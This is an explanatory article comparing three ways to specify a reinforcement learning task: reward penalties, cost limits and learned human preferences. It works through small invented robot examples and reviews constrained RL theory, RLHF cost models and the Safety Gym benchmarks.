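# Specifying one task by reward, cost constraint or human preference within a single benchmark

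## What it means to specify one task three ways

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. A designer can tell the agent what counts as acting well by writing a reward function, which gives a number for each situation and action, and having the agent make the total as large as possible. The designer can also add a second number, a cost that counts unwanted events, and set a limit on it. Alternatively, people can compare pairs of recordings of behaviour and say which is better, and a program then works out a reward from their answers. Researchers have studied all three methods at length, but mostly in separate papers with separate test tasks. It is unclear whether any single testbed lets them specify the same task in all three ways and compare the results fairly. A literature search in late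 2026 found partial attempts but no complete benchmark.

### One delivery robot

A designer wants a robot to carry parcels quickly across a room to a drop-off point and seldom touch the vases on the floor. This example borrows from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In Safety Gym, a robot earns reward for reaching goal positions, while a separate cost signal is 1 whenever it does something unsafe, such as touching or moving a fragile block, and 0 otherwise.

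Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) set out the standard vocabulary in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The environment is the room and its physics, and a state describes the situation at one moment. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and it may include some randomness. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and the return is the total reward along it.

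Suppose the robot can learn three routes, and it earns 20 points for arriving and loses 1 for every second it takes (the numbers are invented).

| Route | Time | Return | Average touches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vases | 8 s | 12 | 1.1 |
| Curving around most of them | 11 s | 9 | 0.1 |
| Along the wall | 15 s | 5 | 0 |

**Reward with a fixed penalty.** The designer subtracts a fixed number of points for each touch, and the agent maximises what remains. With a penalty below 3, the straight route still scores best. Between 3 and 40 the curved route does, and above 40 the robot creeps along the wall. The designer cannot derive the range from 3 to 40 from the phrase "seldom touch a vase", because it depends on which routes the room allows. They may find it only by training the robot. Ray and colleagues object more generally that a designer cannot check, before running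 the algorithm, which trade-off weight corresponds to the safety they want. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Ray and colleagues add that even a weight that leads to a safe final policy does not keep the agent safe during training.

Some papers call this reward shaping. One of them, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recent benchmark, notes that this approach leaves the designer to balance performance against safety. The term also has an older, narrower meaning. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) cites a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues, who showed that one family of shaping terms speeds up learning without changing the optimal policy. A penalty for touching vases is meant to change the optimal policy, so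 it isn't shaping in this narrower sense.

**Reward with a cost limit.** Here the designer leaves the reward alone and states a limit: on average, at most 0.1 touches per run. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Most papers trace it to Altman's 1999 book, which deals, in the description by its publisher Routledge, with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In the form that Ray and colleagues use, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

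$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where r is the reward at each step, c the cost, and d the limit. The straight route breaks the limit. Both other routes respect it, and the curved one earns more, so the curved route is the answer.

Many algorithms still find that answer with a penalty, but they set its weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, during training. The agent maximises return minus the multiplier times cost. After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier in proportion to the gap between the average cost and the limit, raising it if the cost is above the limit and lowering it, but never below zero, if the cost is below. If the robot's multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 2, the robot first drives straight and exceeds the limit by 1.0 touches, so the multiplier rises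 to 2. The straight route still scores higher, 9.8 to 8.8, so the multiplier rises to 4. The curved route then scores higher, 8.6 to 7.6, and because its touches are exactly at the limit, the multiplier stops changing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning: From First Principles to Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation".

In real training, however, the policy changes gradually and the cost estimates are noisy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update behaves like integral control, responding to the violation accumulated so far. The multiplier keeps rising while the policy is still adjusting, so it overshoots and the cost oscillates around the limit. They damp the oscillations by adding terms that respond to the violation's current size and trend.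 *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), which proposes another controller, adds that large multipliers can destabilise learning and that the older updates need retuning for each environment. A designer who sets a cost limit therefore doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, but does have to choose the settings of the controller that adjusts it.

In the third form, people watch pairs of recorded runs and pick the better one, and the designer writes no formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and showed them pairs of one- to two-second clips. The contractors could prefer either clip, call them equal or decline to judge. A neural network, the reward model, then learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained on the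 network's output.

The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. If two recordings A and B have total scores R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,R(A) - R(B)}}.$$

Suppose run A takes the straight route with one touch, and run B takes the curved route with none. An annotator feels, without ever saying so, that a touch should take 5 points off a run's score. Then R(A) = 12 − 5 = 7 and R(B) = 9, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, that the annotator chooses B. Adding 100 points to both scores would change nothing, because the probability depends only on the difference between them. Fitting works in the other direction, inferring the difference from the choices. If people choose B in 88 per cent of such pairs, the reward model learns a gap of about 2 points. If they split evenly, it learns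 a gap of zero, which here would mean that a touch takes off 3 points. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which would lower the predicted share from 88 to 84 per cent.

The numbers in this example let all three forms pick out the same route. Not every task translates so neatly.

### The intended standard and the form of specification

The designer starts with an intended standard, a full account of what they want. It is used to score the robot's behaviour, but the robot never sees it. The form of specification is how the designer conveys the task to the robot, whether as reward, cost limit or comparisons. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) makes nearly the same distinction, using terms from Ortega and Maini. They separate the ideal specification, which the designer intended, from the design specification, which the designer implemented,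 and call the gap between them misspecification. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) expresses this with a true reward r*, which represents the designer's preferences, and a proxy r̂, which the agent optimises instead. The designer may also know things the agent cannot. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), the designer and agent receive separate streams of observations, and in some cases the designer's contains more information. For example, a supervisor might notice a cracked vase that the robot's sensors miss.

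An experiment can measure the gap between a proxy and the true objective only if somebody has written the true objective down. The cleaning gridworld paper builds this gap into its environment so that experiments can measure exactly how a remedy affects it. Christiano and colleagues used existing tasks with known rewards, hid the reward from the agent and then used it to score the agent. They also ran a simulated annotator, a program that answered each query by checking which clip had earned more of the hidden reward.

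Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that learning from human comparisons is useful in practice where no reward function exists to score against. But a controlled test of the three specifications has to use tasks where the designer could have written a reward function, and those are the tasks where human comparisons are least needed. I don't think any benchmark can fully escape this problem.

### Hard constraints and limits on an average

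A limit of 0.1 touches per run applies to the average, so a policy that makes 99 clean deliveries and then knocks into ten vases on the hundredth meets it exactly. Nobody would accept that policy if the objects on the floor were small children. A hard constraint, which must hold in every case, defines a different task.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common ways to write a safety constraint. A limit on expected total cost is among the most popular, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as return, so the two can be added together. Other formulations cap the expected cost at each time step, cap the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the total cost to stay within the limit with probability one. Some of these constraints imply others. The probability of at least one touch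 cannot exceed the expected number of touches, so the robot's limit of 0.1 expected touches per run also guarantees that the probability of any contact in a run is at most 0.1. Since costs are never negative, an expected total cost limit of zero forces the cost to be zero with probability one.

When the cost limit is above zero, experiments show a difference between meeting it on average and meeting it in every run. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, where doing the task well tended to incur safety cost. Two standard constrained methods met the limit on average by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Individual runs therefore varied widely, and some looked much like those of an agent with no constraint. *Sauté RL* instead shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains and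 penalises it heavily once the budget is gone. On a simpler pendulum task, this kept every test run within the limit, while the standard methods still produced runs that broke it.

### What a controlled comparison must hold equal

Suppose a laboratory trains the delivery robot once from each form of specification, and one robot does better. The laboratory can attribute the difference to the form only if four other things match.

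First, all three specifications must try to convey the same intended standard. If the penalty deducts 5 points per touch, the limit allows one touch in ten runs, and the annotators were told only to "be careful", the laboratory has trained robots for three different tasks.

The information and effort supplied must also match, which is difficult. A written cost function gives a number at every time step, and Tomilin and colleagues train for 500 million steps. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots from 700 human answers, each of which, ties aside, carries at most one bit. But someone had to devise the cost function and perhaps retrain the robot several times to set the penalty. Equal counts of feedback don't guarantee equal information or effort. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns rewards from several kinds of feedback, fixes a feedback budget for each environment for fairness. In its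 gridworlds the budget is 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and one demonstration, but it is unclear whether one demonstration is worth 64 comparisons. Training on the true reward also doesn't always give the best performance. On some tasks agents trained on human answers did better, perhaps because, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, the answers gave a better-shaped signal.

The learner should also stay the same, using the same algorithm where possible and the same amount of training and tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends, at a minimum, trying the same number of settings for each method, because the best of many noisy results looks good even when the settings are all equivalent. The fixed penalty complicates this because its weight is part of the specification and also an obvious thing to tune. A researcher who tries ten weights and keeps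 the one that scores best on the hidden standard has leaked information about that standard to the robot trained with the penalty.

The last condition is scoring, and the ranking of the three routes depends on the rule used. The straight route ranks first on return alone. With 5 points off for each touch, it ranks second with 6.5, behind the curved route with 8.5 and ahead of the wall route with 5. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, which puts the straight route last. None of these rules is neutral, either. Taking off 5 points per touch is exactly what the fixed-penalty robot trained on, and checking the limit of 0.1 favours the robot that trained with that limit.

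### Why results from different papers do not add up to a comparison

Published numbers can't replace the experiment, because papers that use Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, apply different standards even when they use the same form of specification. *SGPC* (2026) sets the cost limit at 25 by default, with further tests at 15 and 5. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses 10. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses 0 because it aims at hard constraints, and it reports the probability that a run is safe. An agent with an average cost of 20 would meet the default limit in the first paper but exceed the limits in the other two.

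There are reasons for some of this variety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) sets its limits task by task. When it tested a uniform limit of 20, returns on the Push and Button tasks fell to near zero for every method, including the one trained on the true cost, so using a single limit for all tasks would have provided very little information about those two.

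The papers also score results differently. The offline paper rescales returns by the best and worst runs in its dataset, so its scores are hard to compare meaningfully with raw returns from other papers. It averages over three training runs with 20 test episodes each, while *SGPC* uses five runs with 100 episodes each. Rankings can change even without such differences. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) collects evidence that the order of algorithms depends on their settings, the environment and the length of training.

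These differences are all among papers that give the agent a reward and score its cost against a limit. Christiano and colleagues replace the reward formula with human answers and score only total reward, so a comparison between their work and these papers fails all four conditions.

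## When a reward, a constraint and a set of comparisons describe the same task

A fair test needs all three specifications to convey the same standard, but some standards cannot be expressed in all three forms. The delivery robot was an easy case because its limit of 0.1 touches per run happened to equal the average for the curved route. If the designer had allowed 0.5 touches, the best policy would have been to take the straight route on 40 per cent of runs and the curved route on the rest. No fixed penalty reliably produces that mixture, and a person who compares one run with another cannot express a preference for it.

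A designer who has only a reward function can easily turn it into a constrained problem by adding a limit so loose that every policy meets it. Translating between the two forms becomes difficult when a limit binds.

### Two routes and a cost limit of 0.4

Suppose a robot has only two routes. The safe one earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 0, the risky one earns 3 at a cost of 1, and the designer allows an average cost of 0.4 per run. If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, its expected reward is 1 + 2p and its expected cost is p. Reward grows with p, so the best permitted policy takes the risky route 40 per cent of the time, for an expected reward of 1.8.

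Now the designer drops the limit and subtracts a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost. The expected score becomes 1 + (2 − λ)p. This is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end of p's range unless λ = 2, when the line is flat.

| Risky runs | Reward | Cost | Score with penalty 1.9 | Score with penalty 2 | Score with penalty 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.96 |
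| 100% | 3 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a penalty of 1.9, the robot always takes the risky route and breaks the limit. With a penalty of 2.1, it always takes the safe route and earns 0.8 points less reward than it could within the limit. At exactly 2, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the 40 per cent policy is among the best, but the penalty does not favour it over the others.

Even a clever search for the right penalty would not solve this, because some constrained problems can only be solved by a random policy, whereas every ordinary problem with a single reward function has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. *ReLOAD* (2023), which proposes a training method for constrained problems, calls the belief that such a search would work the "Scalarization Fallacy". The main exception in *ReLOAD* is a limit close to the highest or lowest possible value, where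 a penalty can work. The same exception applies here. A limit of 1 permits the risky route on every run, which any penalty below 2 produces, and a limit of 0 requires the safe route, which any penalty above 2 produces.

A fixed penalty can still fail if the designer bans random choices, as an engineer might want to. Suppose the robot must pick a single route, and we add a third with a reward of 1.7 and a cost of 0.4. This is now the best route within the limit. With a penalty of 2, it scores 0.9 and the other two score 1 each. With any other penalty, it falls further behind the highest-scoring route. The designer could still write a completely different reward that rewards the robot only for taking the third route, but would already have to know that this route is the right one. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any non-random policy is optimal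 under some reward function, provided the policy depends only on the current state.

### What the Lagrange multiplier does in this case

An agent trained with a cost limit usually relies on a penalty too, and the same straight line causes a problem for the penalty's adjustable weight, the multiplier. Suppose the multiplier starts at 1.85 and the step size is 0.5. The robot takes the risky route, exceeds the limit by 0.6, and the multiplier rises to 2.15. The robot then switches to the safe route, comes in 0.4 under the limit, and the multiplier falls to 1.95. It next moves to 2.25, then 2.05, then back to 1.85, where the cycle restarts. The robot takes the risky route in two of the five steps, or 40 per cent, and its average reward is 1.8. These averages are right, but at each step the robot follows a policy that is either always risky or always safe, so a laboratory that stops training and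 keeps the latest policy gets one of those two.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) study the general case of this behaviour in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a monitoring robot with a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the robot then spends exactly a third of its time at each of the three locations. A robot that always chooses the same site from the base neglects the other. They show that no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that the robot learns to meet the requirement.

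To fix this, they keep adjusting the multiplier after training. They train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input alongside the state, and when the robot is in use, the multiplier continues to rise and fall with the robot's recent record, so it serves as a memory of which requirements have not been met. Under their assumptions, which include the existence of a policy that meets every requirement with some margin, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. This complicates comparisons between forms of specification, because the agent with the limit now has a memory that the agent with the fixed penalty lacks, and part of any difference between them may come from that memory.

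Neural-network policies usually include some randomness and change gradually, so the final policy may well end up near the right mixture, but the basic multiplier method doesn't guarantee it. The goal of *ReLOAD* is a method whose final policy solves the constrained problem.

### Optimal policies and orderings of policies

Whether two specifications describe the same task depends on what counts as a task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three definitions: a set of acceptable behaviours, an ordering of behaviours from worse to better, and an ordering of individual trajectories. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. Such rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but Abel and colleagues find some tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

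One well-known type of counterexample is an "exclusive or". Suppose a robot passes two junctions on every run, and the designer wants it to go either left then right or right then left, with no preference between the two. A Markov reward assigns a number to each turn at each junction, and a policy's score is the sum of those numbers. The scores of left-right and right-left add up to the same total as the scores of left-left and right-right, because both pairs contain the same four turns. The two wanted policies therefore can't both score higher than the two unwanted ones. Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that, for any of their three kinds of task, either construct a suitable Markov reward or determine that none exists. The algorithms run in polynomial time, so someone building a benchmark could use them to screen small tasks before asking designers to write rewards.

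Skalse and Abate mostly define a task by how it orders policies. They reason that training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so a reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly as well. The delivery robot shows how this is stricter than agreeing only on the best policy. A penalty of 5 points per touch and a limit of 0.1 both put the curved route first, but the penalty ranks the straight route second and the limit ranks it last. If training goes slightly wrong and the robot learns the second-best route, it drives through the vases under the penalty but creeps along the wall under the limit.

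One of the objectives Skalse and Abate analyse is close to a cost limit. It ranks policies that meet a threshold by a second reward, and places below them the policies that miss it, ranked by how close they come. In the two-route example, policies rank higher as the share of risky runs rises from 0 to 40 per cent, then drop sharply because every policy beyond that point breaks the limit. A Markov reward cannot reproduce this ordering, because its expected return is a straight line in that share and cannot peak in the middle. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if any Markov reward reproduces an ordering built from several rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards does too. No weighted sum reproduces the threshold ordering except in trivial cases, where every policy meets the threshold, no policy does, or the two rewards rank all policies identically.

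They compare this theorem to Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining a group's preferences. Roughly, if the group must be indifferent whenever every member is, and everyone judges gambles by their average value, then the group's score must be a weighted sum of the members' scores. For the robot, speed and safety take the place of the members.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

The broadest study of these relationships is *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023), which compares 17 formalisms, or general ways of writing down an objective. It defines a task as an ordering of policies. One formalism can express another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ordering that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered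 pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

The list does not name the constrained Markov decision process or human comparison, but several of its entries are close enough to show where both would fit.

| Formalism | How it ranks policies |
|---|---|
| Markov rewards | By the average discounted total of a number given to each step |
| Functions from trajectories to reals | By the average of any score given to a whole run |
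| Linear temporal logic | By the probability that a logical statement about the run is true |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | By any function of the average discounted total |
| Outer multi-objective reinforcement learning | By any function of several such averages |
| Trajectory lottery orderings | By directly ranking the distributions of runs that policies produce |

A reward with a cost limit fits under outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, which here applies a function to the average reward and average cost. If the cost is within the limit, the function returns a value that increases with reward, and otherwise it returns a lower value. "Outer" means that the function applies after the averaging. The order matters because, as Subramani and colleagues prove, scoring each whole run and then averaging the scores cannot express the wish that something should happen with at least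 a certain probability, with no preference for more. To encourage a particular run, the score must rank it above the alternatives, and then a higher probability of that run is always better. So a designer can't solve the two-route problem by letting the reward depend on the whole run.

Human comparisons of single runs can at best specify a function from trajectories to reals, because an agent trained on them maximises the average score of a run. In the two-route example, an annotator can prefer the risky run or the safe run, but can't express "at most 40 per cent risky" this way, because that limit applies to a set of runs. An annotator could express it by comparing batches, such as a hundred runs from one robot with a hundred from another. Comparing batches is closer to the last row of the table, but annotators would have to watch many more runs.

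Comparisons of whole runs can still carry more information than a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of a designer who prefers a reliable 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They show that no Markov reward can express this caution by rescaling the return nonlinearly, for example by making each additional point count for less. A score for whole runs can express it. If runs worth 0, 5 and 11 points receive scores of 0, 5 and 8, the gamble averages 4, which is less than the reliable policy's 5. An annotator's answers might reveal this caution through a strong preference for 5 over 0 and a weaker one, relative to the gap in points, for 11 over 5. But Subramani and colleagues note that many reward-learning methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, fit a reward model that assigns a number to each step. Such a model loses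 any information that a Markov reward cannot express. This loss comes from the learner's architecture rather than from the human comparisons.

Hard constraints are most naturally written in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the robot never touches a vase". If a robot runs forever with a one-in-a-million chance of touching a vase at each step, it will eventually touch one, so the probability that the statement is true is zero, compared with one for a robot that has no chance of touching a vase. A policy's discounted Markov reward changes only slightly when the policy changes slightly, and Subramani and colleagues use this smoothness to prove that temporal logic can express some orderings of policies that no Markov reward can match. However, a temporal logic statement is either true or false of each run, so it cannot strictly rank three non-random policies in an environment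 without chance. A designer who wants to rank three routes by speed therefore needs another kind of specification.

### Whether a limit on an average is a reasonable thing to want

There is an old argument that a score can express any preferences a rational designer would have. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem (1944) shows that preferences over gambles match the average of some score if and only if they satisfy a few axioms. Subramani and colleagues apply the theorem to reinforcement learning to show that, when only finitely many runs are possible, any ordering of run distributions that no whole-run score can produce must violate the axioms of continuity or independence.

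The cost limit of 0.4 violates both independence and continuity. Independence requires that if the designer prefers A to B, mixing each half and half with C preserves that preference. Let A be the policy that takes the risky route 40 per cent of the time, B the policy that is always safe and C the policy that is always risky. With this limit, A ranks above B. After mixing with C, the A mixture takes the risky route 70 per cent of the time and the B mixture 50 per cent. Both exceed the limit, so the B mixture ranks higher because its cost is lower. Continuity fails because adding any share of C to A, however small, pushes it over the limit and below B.

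Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are reasonable or whether the axioms should take precedence. Much depends on where the limit comes from. A designer who just dislikes broken vases probably has some rate at which they would trade seconds for vases, and would find it odd that 0.40 touches is fine but 0.41 is worse than never taking the risky route. The limit spares this designer from choosing a penalty, but a fixed penalty would represent the preference better if anyone knew its size. For a designer whose insurance lapses above 0.4 touches, the sharp cutoff is real. Whoever builds a benchmark has to decide which designer it is modelling, because scoring by a limit or by a penalty favours the agent trained the same way.

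Constraints can't express every task either. Subramani and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Miura that some sets of acceptable policies can't be captured by setting a minimum for each of several rewards. They also find that regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term for how random the policy is, can express some orderings of policies that outer nonlinear rewards and temporal logic can't, while each of those can express some that regularised reinforcement learning can't.

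Subramani and colleagues' map covers only stationary policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. Their negative results carry over to policies with memory, but some of the positive ones do not. Some of the expressive power is also only theoretical. Outer multi-objective learning needs one reward for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full range, which comes to 400 rewards for a tiny world with 10 states and 4 actions. A single reward with a single cost limit needs only two. They did not study how hard each formalism is to train on, although they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

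### Reward shaping that changes the task and reward shaping that does not

The reward shaping that Ng and colleagues studied in 1999, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, is potential-based. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole run the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential at the end of every run is zero, what remains is −Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the robot does.

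Suppose the potential of a position is minus its distance in metres from the drop-off point, and there is no discounting. A robot that starts 10 metres away earns a point for each metre it gets closer and loses a point for each metre it retreats. Whichever route it takes, it has earned exactly 10 extra points when it arrives, so the extra reward gives it quicker feedback during learning without changing the ranking of the routes.

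A penalty of 5 points per touch takes an average of 5.5 points from the straight route, 0.5 from the curved route and nothing from the wall route, so it can change which route is best. A designer could try to express the penalty as a potential by giving states with a broken vase a potential of −5. The robot would lose 5 points when the vase broke and get them back at the end of the run, when the potential returned to zero.

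*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for training language models with a learned reward for helpfulness and a learned cost for harm. It calls its fixed-penalty baseline "reward shaping" and cites Ng and colleagues (1999) for it. This baseline generally has a different optimal policy from the reward alone, although a reader who knows the 1999 theorem might conclude that the two policies are the same.

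No number of comparisons between complete runs that begin in the same state can distinguish a reward from the same reward with potential-based shaping. Shaping adds the same amount to both runs' totals, so the difference between them doesn't change. It doesn't matter which reward the agent learns, because both have the same optimal policies.

### Why comparisons cannot reveal a cost limit

The same kind of ambiguity is a serious problem for costs. Suppose annotators compare pairs of runs and pick the less harmful one, and a model learns a cost from their choices. The Bradley–Terry model again uses only the difference between the two total costs, so if the runs have equal length, adding a constant to the cost of every step doesn't change any predicted choice.

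Adding the same constant to the learned cost of every run doesn't affect an agent that only minimises cost, but it can affect an agent with a cost limit. Suppose a safe run costs 0, a risky run costs 1, and the limit is 0.4, so only the safe run is allowed. A learned model that gives the runs costs of 5 and 6 agrees with every comparison but forbids both. A model that gives them −5 and −4 also agrees with every comparison but permits both. The comparisons contain no information for choosing between these models.

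Comparing runs of different lengths helps a little, because adding a constant to the value of every step changes the longer run's total by more. We can therefore use the choices to infer where zero lies on the scale for a single step. We still can't infer the cost limit, because an annotator can judge one run worse than another whether both are acceptable or neither is.

The unit of cost is also uncertain. The split in annotators' choices shows the size of the cost gap between two runs only if annotators sometimes make mistakes, and make them as often as the formula predicts. If they always pick the less harmful run, a model with a gap of 1 and a model with a gap of 10 match the order equally well, so a limit of 0.4 touches has no fixed meaning on such a scale.

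### Safety labels as comparisons with an imagined case

The usual fix is to have annotators mark each item as safe or unsafe, in addition to saying which of two items is more harmful. Dai and colleagues build these labels into the Bradley–Terry model by imagining an extra response on the boundary between safe and unsafe and giving it a cost of zero. Each label then counts as a comparison with the imagined response, where unsafe means more harmful and safe means less harmful. Nobody has to write the imagined response, because only its cost enters the formula.

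Their sign convention is easy to get backwards. In each pair, the "winner" y_w is the more harmful response and y_l is the less harmful one. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and a higher cost C means more harm. The cost model learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)\big],$$

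where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The first part of the loss is small when the model gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The second part is small when harmful responses have costs above zero and harmless ones have costs below zero.

One of their examples is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B answers in full. B is more helpful but also more harmful, so it is the winner in the harm data, with s = +1 for B and s = −1 for A. If the model gives B a cost of 2 and A a cost of −1 (invented costs), the comparison contributes 0.05 to the loss, the label on B contributes 0.13 and the label on A contributes 0.31, for a total of 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs gives B a cost of 5 and A a cost of 2. The comparison still contributes 0.05, because it depends only on the difference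 between the costs, so comparisons alone cannot correct the shift. But the label on A now contributes 2.13, because the model has given a harmless response a positive cost, which marks it as harmful. The total rises to 2.18, and training pushes the costs back down.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* uses the same construction for robots, with the opposite coding. A safe run is labelled 1 and an unsafe run 0, and the preferred run in a pair has the lower cost. The imagined run has a true cost equal to the limit and a learned cost of zero, so the probability that a run is safe is σ(−C). The loss is the same apart from the notation. Anyone who combines data from the two projects has to flip the labels and the order within each pair.

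A zero point gives training a level to compare the average cost against, which the Lagrange multiplier requires. Dai and colleagues observe that if the cost model could not classify responses and the multiplier were not updated, only the fixed penalty would remain.

### What the labels still leave out

If a cost counts touches, an average of zero means there were no touches. A learned cost with a zero point can average zero even when some responses are harmful, because it is negative for every response the model classifies as safe. For example, one harmful response with a cost of 2 and two harmless ones with a cost of −1 each average out to zero. Dai and colleagues would have liked to require a cost of at most zero for every response, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that. They limit the average cost instead, and add an adjustable constant to it to control how often harmful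 responses occur. Someone still has to choose this constant, as with a penalty.

For the two-route robot, the labels do not record the limit. If each run is labelled by whether its own cost is within 0.4, as in the robot paper, the safe run is labelled safe and the risky run unsafe. A limit of 0.1 or 0.9 would produce the same labels and therefore the same training data. If the annotators make no mistakes and the model starts with equal costs for both runs, the loss pushes the two costs equally far from zero in opposite directions. The average learned cost is then zero when half the runs are risky. A robot trained on this learned constraint therefore takes the risky route 50 per cent of the time, which is too often for a limit of 0.4 and needlessly cautious for a limit of 0.9. The robot paper attributes underestimated costs to a related weakness of the Bradley–Terry model, which learns the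 order of the costs better than their distribution.

Less reliable annotators could produce more accurate learned costs here. The correct values are the true costs minus the limit, which gives −0.4 for the safe run and 0.6 for the risky one. Minimising the loss would give these values if annotators called the risky run unsafe only 65 per cent of the time and the safe run safe only 60 per cent of the time, and were correspondingly uncertain when comparing the two. No laboratory can rely on its annotators to be wrong in exactly those proportions. It could tell them the limit and have them judge whole batches of runs against it, but the designer would then have specified the constraint explicitly.

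## Control environments that supply rewards, costs or comparisons

Comparing the three forms on one task requires an environment with a known reward and a known cost, and a way to collect judgements about recorded runs. The main suites of simulated tasks each provide only part of this. Safety Gym and its successors have rewards and costs but no annotators. Annotators are available in B-Pref and Uni-RLHF, which have no cost limits. AI Safety Gridworlds, the oldest of these suites, has a reward that the agent observes and a second score that is hidden from it.

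### Safety Gym and its successors

Safety Gym builds environments from a user's choice of one of three robots, one of three tasks and any mixture of obstacles. Ray and colleagues also provide 27 ready-made environments, one for each combination of robot, task and difficulty level. Nine of these contain no unsafe elements and are meant for debugging, which leaves 18 main environments. Depending on the task, the robot moves to a series of goals, presses highlighted buttons or pushes a box to a target. It may have to avoid vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and hazards, which are circles on the floor.

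At each time step the software returns a reward, a separate cost for each kind of unsafe element, and an overall cost. In the main experiments the overall cost counts unsafe steps rather than accidents, so a robot that sits in a hazard for 25 steps has the same cost as one that touches 25 vases for one step each.

Ray and colleagues leave the choice of cost limit in Safety Gym to the human designer. In their experiments, they allow 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. A researcher can also combine the reward and cost signals into a fixed-penalty reward by choosing a weight for the cost.

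The supplied cost sometimes leaves out things a person would notice. The easier Goal environments contain one vase, and hitting it adds no cost. Someone comparing recordings would probably prefer the robot that leaves the vase alone, so human comparisons would specify a different task from the supplied cost unless people were instructed to ignore the vase. In the harder Goal environments, hitting a vase does add to the cost.

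Ray and colleagues score an agent by its average return, its average cost per episode and its cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps. The cost rate shows when a robot learned to avoid collisions only after thousands of them. With their episode length and cost limit, a robot whose average cost over all of training met the limit would have a cost rate of at most 0.025. They concede that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

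In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to its physics simulator stopped receiving updates. They added robots, speed limits, camera-based tasks and multi-agent tasks, and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. The agent still receives a reward and one or more costs. In their main results, they divide each agent's return by that of PPO, a widely used training algorithm, trained on the reward alone, and divide its cost by the limit, which is again 25.

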